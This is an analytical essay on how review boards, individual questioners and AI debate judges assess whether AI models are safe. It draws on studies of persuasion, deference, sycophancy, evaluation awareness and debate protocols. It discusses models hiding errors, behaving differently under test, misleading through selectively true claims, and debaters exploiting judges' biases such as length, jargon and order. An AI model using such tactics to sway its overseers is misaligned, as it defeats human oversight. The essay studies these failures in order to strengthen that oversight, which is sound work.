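Suppose a developer asks a board of eight of its own staff whether a new model is safe enough to release. The members studied similar subjects and read the same papers, and six of them already lean towards release. Discussion will probably make the board more confident, and much of what its members hear will favour release. A board of outside critics who all lean against release would face the same problem, and so would forecasters who discuss AI risk only with people who share their outlook.

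These are extrapolations, because the experiments concern politics, juries and everyday dilemmas. Most of the questions had no correct answer, so the experiments show what makes opinions shift but not what makes them accurate. The strongest case is for changing who sits on the board. If the initial private judgments show that nearly everyone leans towards release, the developer should add several people who know the subject and lean the other way, since one dissenter is unlikely to know all the missing objections. Job titles and employers are only a rough guide to who will bring new arguments, because a researcher from a rival company may have learned the same ones. If confidentiality keeps outsiders off the board, they can read a description of the safety case and send in written objections before the board meets.

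The briefing should not come only from the team that built the model. Someone who thinks the safety case holds and someone who thinks it fails should each write the best argument for their view and check the other's facts. The briefing should include every serious argument, with some indication of its strength, even if one side has more. If one side has six good arguments and the other has three, cutting the list to three each would leave readers 50% confident in the first side when the evidence supports 89%.

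The moderator should have no vote and no stake in the release date. The moderator can keep a visible list of arguments, add each one only once, and ask for something new when a member restates a position. This discourages repetition, which Brauer et al. found makes attitudes more extreme, and the list shows whether new reasons accompanied a change of view. The moderator should also go through the objections in the briefing, even if nobody on the board wants to raise them.

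Members can discuss all this without saying whether they favour release. Withholding their positions conflicts somewhat with the earlier advice to reveal everyone's estimates once the facts have been shared, but when most estimates fall on one side, revealing them shows members what the majority thinks. Such a board might do better to circulate only the reasons and then combine members' final private judgments by a rule fixed in advance. The form should ask for answers on a scale with fixed ends, such as the probability of a particular failure within a year. An open-ended question, such as how many more months of testing the model needs, would let the board talk the number upward, as the juries did with damages.

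## Questioning the AI system itself

Anyone can ask a model in a chat window to justify its answer, which takes less effort than convening a review board. The person can ask for evidence, point out what looks wrong and then decide whether to accept the answer, but they do this without a second system to argue the other side or a colleague who has seen different facts.

People working in groups can recognize a good argument for the answer to a logic puzzle even when they couldn't solve it themselves, which gives some reason for hope. But the members of those groups had similar knowledge and talked at similar speeds. A model may draw on far more knowledge than the person questioning it has, it writes much faster, and its developers may have trained it partly on whether people liked its replies.

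### Short conversations and right answers

Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who answered difficult questions with a language model's help did better than either people or the model working alone. They suggested that skilled questioning, such as cross-examining the model, had contributed.

Gabriel Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts for *Confirmation bias*. On the factual questions, people whose final answer was right had taken an average of 4.52 turns with the model, compared with 5.60 for people whose final answer was wrong. The gap was wider in a replication with a stronger model, at 3.61 turns against 5.80. In the original data, people did best when they hadn't talked to the model.

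The simple explanation Recchia and colleagues propose is that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the others, which gives 47.5% right. A model gets 70% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. Together they score 30% plus 70% of the remaining 70%, or 79%, which is better than either alone, even though the person never assessed an argument. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same strategy yields 96.5%, so the person adds 1.5 points instead of 9, and would add nothing if the model knew everything the person knows.

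Hard questions may lead to both long conversations and wrong answers. The reanalysis didn't control for difficulty, so it can't rule out this explanation. On a second set of questions, about long stories, right and wrong answers followed conversations of almost the same length (4.53 and 4.54 turns). That counts slightly against the explanation, but those participants had only five minutes, which may have evened out the lengths. In a later experiment by Recchia and colleagues, where nearly every question was hard for the participants, short conversations didn't predict right answers. That result fits the difficulty explanation, but it also fits the idea that people defer when they don't know, because hardly anyone knew the answers.

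The two explanations also overlap, since a question is easy for someone who already knows the answer. So the turn counts don't show that longer questioning makes people less accurate, though they do weaken the case that skilled questioning produced the original gains. Testing the effect of length would require randomly assigning people to short or long conversations about the same questions.

### When the conversation makes things worse

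In that later experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first gave a probability for each answer, then chatted freely with GPT-3.5, then gave new probabilities. Their instructions included the questioning strategies that Bowman and colleagues had thought useful. Before chatting, half the participants also read a one-turn debate in which the model argued for each answer.

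Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat. Afterwards, those who had only chatted were right 69% of the time, and those who had also read the one-turn debate, 73%. The model alone was right 75% of the time. Talking to it helped people a lot, but they would have done at least as well by accepting its first answer to every question.

The model's first answer was wrong on one question per participant, or 192 in total. Participants got 72 of these right, and Recchia and colleagues read those conversations to find out how. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer once the participant asked about it. Another 12 were due to things like slips, luck and outside knowledge. In the remaining 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several replies, or did both.

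Those 40 are a success for questioning. But an overall accuracy of 71% implies that people also failed to accept about 100 of the 576 answers the model had right, so they lost more correct answers than they gained.

Accepting every answer the model gives is the deference baseline, and it belongs alongside the four baselines set out earlier. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $c$ the share of its wrong answers that the questioner corrects, and $f$ the share of its right answers that the questioner fails to accept. On questions with two options, accuracy after the conversation is

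$$a(1-f) + (1-a)c$$

This is higher than $a$ only if $(1-a)c$ is greater than $af$. For a model that is right 75% of the time, $c$ has to be more than three times $f$. In the experiment, $c$ was 37.5% and $f$ was about 18%, so $c$ was only about twice $f$.

The requirement gets stricter as models improve:

| Accuracy of the model alone | Share of right answers a questioner can afford to lose while correcting 37.5% of the wrong ones |
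|---|---|
| 75% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 4.2% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

When a model is 99% accurate, someone who wrongly rejects one in a hundred of its right answers ends up less accurate than someone who never checks. Checking can still be worthwhile, because accuracy treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer about a dangerous model is twenty times as bad as rejecting a right one, the 72 corrected errors far outweigh the 100 lost right answers. An assessment should therefore report $c$ and $f$ separately.

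The one-turn debate had a similar trade-off. In an exploratory analysis, people who had read arguments for both answers were more accurate when the model was wrong. But their probabilities were less well calibrated overall, probably because the other group trusted the model more and the model was usually right.

### Why looking it up didn't help

People chatting with a model have no outside source to check it against, and these participants spent only about seven minutes on each question. For their main study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to each answer 48 questions on much the same subjects over several weeks. Participants gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final probability. They knew that the model was usually but not always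 right. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had suggested to help them check its answer.

The model was right 75% of the time. People with the suggestions were right 73% of the time, and people without them 74%. Each participant had done about 16 hours of research, and on average they would have done no worse by accepting the model's answers.

The research also made people more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong, though by a smaller amount. Many participants took the lack of contrary evidence as confirmation. One, struggling with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

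Some increase in confidence is reasonable when a search for errors in a model's answer finds none. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and a search would expose 30% of its errors without ever casting doubt on a right answer. Finding nothing should then raise confidence from 75% to 81%. If the search would expose only 10% of errors, confidence should rise to just 77%. A reviewer should therefore ask how likely the search was to find an error, if there was one, before treating the lack of findings as support for the answer.

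The searches GPT-4 suggested for checking its answers probably weren't very likely to expose its mistakes. Experts in law, medicine and other fields judged that only 39% of the suggestions for questions it had got wrong would point a non-expert in a useful direction. Even among those the model had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. Someone who checks an answer using the model's own suggestions can end up confirming only the parts that are true.

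Recchia and colleagues tested simple methods with non-experts and models that are now old, so better methods or expert questioners might do better. But their results fit a wider pattern. They cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the person, the combination typically did worse than the AI. (The overall loss disappeared when the review counted only studies from 2022 and 2023.)

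### Long explanations

A questioner who asks for more detail usually gets a longer answer, and length is persuasive in itself. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. The shortest had about nine words, such as a bare statement that the model was somewhat sure of its answer, and the long ones typically had 64 to 115, depending on the model.

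People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, they would be more confident in the right one about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the shortest, compared with 50% for guessing. Differences in question difficulty can't explain this result, because the same questions appeared with explanations of every length.

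The models' internal probabilities were much more informative, favouring the right answer 75% to 78% of the time by the same measure, compared with about 59% to 60% for people reading the models' ordinary explanations. People's judgments improved when Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to these probabilities, so that an explanation expressed uncertainty when the probability was low. This is a promising fix for honest mistakes, but it requires the developer to have access to reliable internal probabilities and the model's wording to follow them.

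### Many claims, delivered quickly

The largest experiments on conversational persuasion suggest why long answers are effective. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told which they were talking to.

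The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could earn bonuses for being persuasive. The AI systems still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. Debaters who came back for coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, didn't improve significantly.

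An AI system lost its advantage and was only as persuasive as the coached debaters when the researchers limited its replies to a similar length and speed. Without those limits, the AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims the system made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

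That correlation doesn't prove that each extra claim changes minds. The researchers limited length and speed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. People may also have had less time to think of objections when replies came quickly. But the number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well than the total number of claims, and people were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of its claims were false. Someone questioning a model faces the same difficulty, because checking a reply with a dozen claims may take much longer than reading and believing it.

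Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An evaluator who records a verdict straight after a conversation may do so when the model's influence is strongest.

### Whether the truth has an advantage

Most policy questions have no correct answer, so those experiments can't show whether AI systems are better at persuading people of true things than false ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. A fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

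The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced much the same result, and the difference in size between the rise and the fall wasn't statistically significant in either experiment.

When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered it by 11. The increase was smaller partly because the model didn't promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead. But even when it did promote the theory, it was less persuasive than before.

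However, checking each claim isn't enough, because a model can mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. In all three of these experiments, most of what the models said in support of the conspiracy theories was accurate, and they remained persuasive in the conversations where their claims were most accurate. In a safety review, a model could truthfully list twenty tests it passed and leave out the one test that matters.

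Other results are more hopeful. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their conspiracy theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. When the researchers told participants that the model had misled them and had it rebut its false claims, belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. In a fourth experiment, with newer models, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points even when its instructions were to raise it. But three other leading models both raised and lowered belief.

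But researchers who knew which claims were false provided the corrections immediately. A person questioning a model about an unsolved alignment problem may have nobody to provide them.

### Asking a model about its own behaviour

Evaluators sometimes want to know why a model did something, such as deleting a file or giving a suspiciously weak answer in a test. The model's explanation can suggest what to investigate, but it is weak evidence unless the model would have answered differently if the real reason had been different.

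Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model deliberately hid an error. The model would deny it 90% of the time if it had hidden the error and 99% of the time if it hadn't. A denial then lowers the reviewer's estimate only to about 9%, while a confession would raise it to about 53%. A denial is always weak evidence when guilty and innocent models both usually give one.

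Even a confession loses value as evidence if the model tends to agree with its accuser. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give the answer its user seems to want, and training on human approval can encourage it. Costello and colleagues found indirect evidence that people might reward it. In their first two experiments, people rated the model's arguments as stronger and the model as more collaborative when it supported the theory they half believed than when it argued against it. If a reviewer's accusation made an innocent model confess 10% of the time, as often as a guilty one, the confession in the example would not help the reviewer judge whether the model was guilty.

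Recchia and colleagues point out that people judging a capable model's claim to be aligned may already be inclined to believe it, because the model is usually right about other things and because their institution wants a good result. They also warn that looking for contradictions, which worked in 2023, would probably fail against a competent deceiver or a model that is consistently wrong.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's audit of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model used tools for reading the model's internal state and linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the same post, cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's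 behaviour. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

A conversation about whether a model is safe looks a lot like a test, so good answers are weak evidence of what the model would do in ordinary use. Telling the model that it isn't being tested doesn't solve the problem, because it may still respond as it would in a test.

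### Before relying on a conversation

Like panel members, the questioner should first write down an answer and a probability, before seeing the model's. It also helps to have a second person research the question without seeing the model's answer, since the freelancers may have gone wrong in their searches partly because they already had an answer to confirm.

The organizers should then try the method on questions with known answers and compare the results with the deference baseline. If the questioner does no better than the model alone, the conversation hasn't improved accuracy, however thorough it seemed. The test should include many questions that the model gets wrong. A 95% accurate model would make only about two errors on a random set of 40 questions, too few to measure what share of errors the questioner catches.

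Outside verification should focus on whatever would change the verdict. The questioner should choose what to check, rather than use the model's list, and decide beforehand what they would expect to find if the answer were wrong. Running the code or reading the log of the model's actions is usually better than asking for another explanation. When only an explanation is available, the questioner can ask three separate copies of the model the same question, with one version worded neutrally and the other two slanted in opposite directions. If the answers shift to match the slant, the questioner should give them little weight.

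Limits on length should apply to each reply more than to the conversation, because nobody has shown that asking more questions does harm. A questioner could ask for no more than three checkable claims at a time and check the important ones before continuing. Sound arguments that need more room can come in stages. Short replies don't offer complete protection, since the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters were on average. If the decision can wait, the questioner should give a final probability a few days later, working from the claims that held up when checked instead of the transcript.

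## Having two AI systems debate before a judge

Someone who questions a single model has to find the flaws in its answer alone. In a debate, a second AI system has a reason to look for them, because it wins if the judge rejects the first system's answer. Supporters hope this will let people judge answers they couldn't check by themselves.

### The protocol

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the procedure in five steps:

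1. Both AI systems see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. One system's win is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

Both systems can pick the right answer and compete to support it better, so neither has to lie. Irving and colleagues intended the procedure mainly for training. Once a system has learned which answers win, developers can take its opening answer and skip the debate. Experimenters usually change the second step, assigning one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one to see whether the honest side wins.

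A debate follows only one line of argument. In the holiday example, the system that recommends Bali has to deal with the passport problem, but nobody has to compare the beaches. If the other system abandons Alaska and suggests Hawaii, it loses, because Bali only had to beat its original answer. Debates can be short, then, if each side picks the point that matters most.

### Why a lie should be hard to defend

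The proposal depends on the claim that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues support this claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. One of their examples is counting prime numbers.

Suppose the question is how many primes there are below one million. The judge can add and can check whether a number is prime, but has no time to check a million of them. The right answer is 78,498, and a dishonest debater says 78,500. The opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. These have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and an opponent who knows the true counts can say which. The dishonest debater then has to split that half in two, and so on. After about 20 splits, they are arguing about whether a single number, such as 91, is prime, and the judge can check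 that. If the debater had told the truth, every challenge would have failed.

In general, write $H(q,x,y)=1$ if the judge sides with the first debater after seeing the question $q$, the debater's statement $x$ and the opponent's reply $y$. The first debater can be sure of winning if

$$\exists x\,\forall y:\ H(q,x,y)=1$$

To win a debate, a debater needs a statement that convinces the judge whatever the opponent replies. Without an opponent, the debater needs only a statement that convinces the judge, and a persuasive falsehood might do that. Each further round adds another "for some statement" or "for every reply" to the condition for winning. With enough rounds, a judge who can make only quick checks could in theory settle any problem in PSPACE. This very large class contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

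This result assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never makes a mistake in the final check. Irving and colleagues call it only an analogy, and worry that people may reject a sound argument because they already disbelieve its conclusion. Many judgments also combine a lot of weak evidence, and it isn't clear that a debate can always reduce that evidence to one decisive point. For example, judging whether a model has a hidden objective may depend on hundreds of small clues, none as easy to check as whether 91 is prime.

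Their first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture, and it named the digit correctly 59% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest debater each named a digit and then took turns choosing pixels to reveal, the honest one won 89% of the time. The dishonest debater could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them.

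### Testing the premise on people

Because language models in 2019 couldn't hold a serious argument, Irving and Askell proposed in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that people play the debaters. An ordinary social science experiment could then test whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. The debaters need practice, because a clumsy liar may lose a debate that a skilled one would win. The judge also needs some way to check the debaters' claims, so two people can't usefully debate the result of a coin toss that the judge will never see.

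Human liars also give themselves away. Irving and Askell describe an informal game in which two people argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and the honest player usually won. But a judge could ruin the game by asking both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, because a person has trouble inventing details that fast. An AI system might not have that trouble, so success with human debaters could make debate look safer than it is.

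### Conflicting results

The early experiments used hard multiple-choice questions about long stories, mostly science fiction. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers. All of them could look at the story. Some also saw quotations that writers had picked to support each answer, and others saw both the quotations and written arguments. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further.

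Perhaps the arguments didn't help because neither writer had responded to the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues added counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes. Under the simpler of two scoring schemes, judges were right 75% of the time without arguments and 72% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could be due to chance.

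*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports a much better result with similar questions. The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short verified quotations. After each round, the judge could ask questions, state a probability for each answer, and either stop or continue for a small penalty. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, in which they heard from only one expert. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges did equally well with debate and consultancy.

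Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debates between language models made judges much more accurate at answering questions about stories they couldn't see. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without it. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 48% without it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and images. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was little better than letting the judge answer directly, and it could reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

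| Experiment | Could the judge see the story? | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, counter-arguments | Yes, for a limited time | 75% | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues | No | About 50% (guessing) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | No | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | No | 48% | 76% |

### What hiding the story changes

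Debate has limited room to help judges who can see the story, because they already get about three-quarters of the questions right. Judges who can't see it would otherwise have to guess, so any genuine quotation is useful to them. Elasky and colleagues point out that some of debate's success in these experiments may come from finding evidence for judges rather than helping them assess arguments.

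That can't explain everything, because the consultants in the experiment by Michael and colleagues could also quote the story, and each could quote twice as much per turn as a single debater. But a consultant defending a wrong answer can leave out the passage that refutes it, while an opposing debater has every reason to quote it. Michael and colleagues traced 52% of the errors in consultancy to consultants who had obscured the relevant evidence.

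The experiments differed in other ways too. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) notes that Michael and colleagues also credited their better result to longer debates and judges' questions. The advantage in Khan's experiments shrank when judges could see the text, which suggests that hiding it matters a lot, but we can't say exactly how much.

Alignment questions can resemble either kind of experiment. If two debaters have searched a million lines of a model's activity logs and the judge hasn't, the logs are like the hidden story, and debate may help a lot as long as the judge can check the debaters' quotations. If the judge has read the whole safety argument and can't tell whether it holds, the situation is closer to the experiments in which debate did little.

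### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions under which debate helps a judge that can see everything. In their experiments, a stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. Another copy of that model, acting as the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and explained why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend an answer it judged to be wrong.

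The judge's score measured how well it recognised both right and wrong solutions, so it couldn't do well by approving everything. In three of five pairings of a stronger and a weaker model, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with a critic than when it heard only the proposer defend the solution. In the other two, the critic made no difference. Where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

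In all three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In one unsuccessful pairing, Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of the judge's correct verdicts. Without a critic, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of them. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and often just summarised what the critic had said. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three successful pairings were also the most capable.

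Successful judges also ended up within three points of the critic's accuracy, so simply accepting the critic's verdict would have worked about as well. This is the deference baseline again, with the critic in place of the model under questioning. A judge adds protection if the critic might be dishonest, but the experiment doesn't show how much, because these critics weren't instructed to deceive anyone.

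Judges who read only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, so later rounds made little difference. For tasks like these, a single independent critique may be enough. Before relying on one, a developer should use problems with known answers to check that the critic is more accurate than the judge working alone, and should read some of the judge's reasoning to see whether the judge verifies anything.

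### Judges who already have an opinion

Most people who judge a question about AI safety will already lean one way. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) chose judges with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and climate change, and found that debate worked better than consultancy. Carro and colleagues then tried topics on which most people have weaker opinions.

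Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or haven't built aircraft that fly faster than sound. The researchers wanted about half of the participants to start with the true general belief, so when the numbers were too uneven, a program removed people at random from the larger group.

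Participants next answered a narrower question about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them and concluded that they weren't viable. People who think such aircraft never existed will tend to choose the second answer. Participants also said how confident they were. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. The copies argued for opposite answers, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy group, Claude instead argued for only one answer, and participants could question it.

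The human results for a single judge were as follows:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence before and after | 58%, then 68% | 57%, then 73% |

The rise with debate was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). Consultancy made people much more confident without making them more accurate, which is a problem when someone has to decide whether to approve a model.

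### How much the human result supports

A final score of 53 out of 92 isn't clearly better than guessing. People tossing coins would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for the score runs from about 47% to 67%. The improvement was significant, but it started from a score below 50%, mainly because only 20% of participants with false general beliefs chose the right specific answer beforehand.

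The comparison with consultancy is also harder because the two groups started ten points apart, and a group that starts with more wrong answers has more to correct. In the consultancy group, 44% of those who were right changed their answer, and so did 41% of those who were wrong, so the consultant was no help in finding the truth. At those rates, the debate group's accuracy would still have risen from 41% to about 47%. Roughly 6 points of the debate group's 16-point gain could therefore be an effect of its low start. The two groups' final scores are also close enough for the difference to be chance.

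The pattern of changes is better evidence that debate helps. Of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer, 35% switched, compared with 11% of the 38 who started with the right one. Low initial accuracy alone wouldn't produce that difference.

Two other groups in the study read debates and answered alone before joining a discussion, so their answers at that stage also show how a single judge does:

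| | Participants | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 38 | 53 | 19 | 4 |
| Before discussion with other people | 127 | 66 | 80 | 21 | 7 |
| Before discussion with two models | 105 | 53 | 57 | 18 | 14 |
| All three | 324 | 157 (48%) | 190 (59%) | 58 | 25 |

Random guessing would produce 190 or more right answers out of 324 only about once in a thousand attempts. This supports a modest version of the headline claim, that short debates moved people towards the truth more often than away from it. But about four in ten answers were still wrong afterwards, and one of the three groups barely improved. The answers also covered only ten topics, so they aren't fully independent. Nobody answered twice without hearing an argument, so some of the improvement may come from thinking about the question again.

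Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. Another group of 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic, and 58% were right. This result, too, is not statistically distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance, so the idea still needs a larger test.

### Model judges

Carro and colleagues ran the same debates past eight models, all of them weaker than the debaters on standard benchmarks. Without any instructions about what to believe, the models did as follows:

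| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 59% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. Nearly every model was still more accurate after the debate than the human judges, although the paper's title says that people correct their judgments through debate and weaker models do not. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate could improve their accuracy only a little. That would not be true of a question nobody can answer yet.

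A more basic problem was that the small models favoured whichever side they read first. Llama was right 83% of the time when the correct argument came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%. Averaging over both orders hides how unreliable these judges are. Anyone using a model as a judge should run each debate in both orders and count the result as inconclusive if the verdict changes.

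Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief, to imitate people with prior opinions. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 slightly further towards the belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, and its accuracy with a false belief rose from 4% to 20%. Because the models had instructions both to keep to the assigned perspective and to revise it for good reasons, these figures partly measure how each model resolved that conflict. They are weaker evidence of how a judge with a real conviction would behave.

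### What an opponent adds, and what a silent judge loses

Groups of people often fail to mention a fact that would change everyone's mind, because they keep discussing facts they all know. A debater who has such a fact wins by using it. An opponent with an assigned side also won't defer to a confident colleague or adopt the majority's view, so the judge hears objections that a friendly panel might never raise. If Mercier is right that people are better at evaluating arguments than at producing them, debate gives the judge the easier job.

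The same fixed sides also have a drawback. Someone discussing a logic puzzle can realize their answer is wrong and drop it, but a debater assigned the wrong answer keeps defending it, so the judge always has to see through the best available case for it. In the debate experiments, one of the two answers was also guaranteed to be right. On a real question, such as why a model failed a test, both debaters may be wrong, and a judge who can only pick a winner has no way to say so. The judge should at least be able to reject both answers.

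A judge who reads a finished transcript also can't clear up a misunderstanding. Irving and Askell held an informal debate on whether two classes of computational problem are probably equal. A layperson who followed it with little chance to interact misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the layperson was thinking, so a simple mistake went uncorrected. In their next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout.

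It's less clear how often questions help. Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy in a preliminary test with models, and they say this agrees with Khan's results. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people could question the consultant but not the debaters, yet they improved only with debate. Questioning one advocate evidently didn't make up for the lack of an opponent.

But these tests used clear questions with two possible answers, which judges rarely misread. A question like "is this model honest?" is much easier to misunderstand. Before the debate starts, the judge could write down what the question means and what evidence would settle it, and both debaters could correct what the judge wrote. This would take a few minutes and would probably have prevented the layperson's misunderstanding in Irving and Askell's debate.

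## Keeping debaters from winning by style

Agreeing on the question beforehand stops a judge from misreading it, but doesn't protect against a debater that has learned what judges like. Training rewards a debater for winning, so it reinforces whatever persuades the judge, whether that is a decisive fact or a confident tone. If the judge tends to believe longer answers, the debater will learn to write longer ones. This kind of judge hacking threatens the idea that lies are harder to defend than to refute, because a debater hardly needs to defend a lie if something else will sway the judge.

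People defer to colleagues who sound sure and to AI systems that make many claims quickly, so the same styles probably sway them when they read a debate. But in a debate an opponent can object to empty rhetoric, which might cancel its effect.

### Four tricks in a detective story

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with four short mysteries. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each side first listed facts in its favour without comment, then argued its case, then rebutted the other. The judges, who hadn't read the story, had to work out who was guilty.

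In most of the debates, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to include one of four tricks:

- Anchoring: the argument leans on information the judge saw early on.
- Fallacies: the argument contains faulty reasoning, such as treating one event as the cause of another because it came first.
- Jargon: the language sounds technical or legal but adds no information.
- Length: the argument is longer and includes an extra supporting reason.

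The researchers gave each trick to the honest side in some debates and to the dishonest side in others. Each of the four stories had one plain debate and two versions of every combination of four tricks and two sides, which made 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a small bonus if they found the culprit.

The tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). If judges would otherwise split evenly, a side would win about 59% of the time when it used a trick and about 41% when its opponent did.

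The estimates for the individual tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own. At most 80 people saw any one trick, so the estimates are weak evidence about which tricks work. The figure for length is also hard to interpret, because a judge might reasonably give some weight to an extra reason.

Liu and colleagues showed each manipulated debate they generated to six language models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of tricks that had already worked on at least one model, and an unfiltered trick would probably do less. The filter doesn't inflate the figure for these particular debates, because it used models' verdicts, while the estimate comes from people's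 judgments. Filtering also resembles a mild form of training. A debater in training makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever works on its judge, so its tricks could easily have a larger effect than these.

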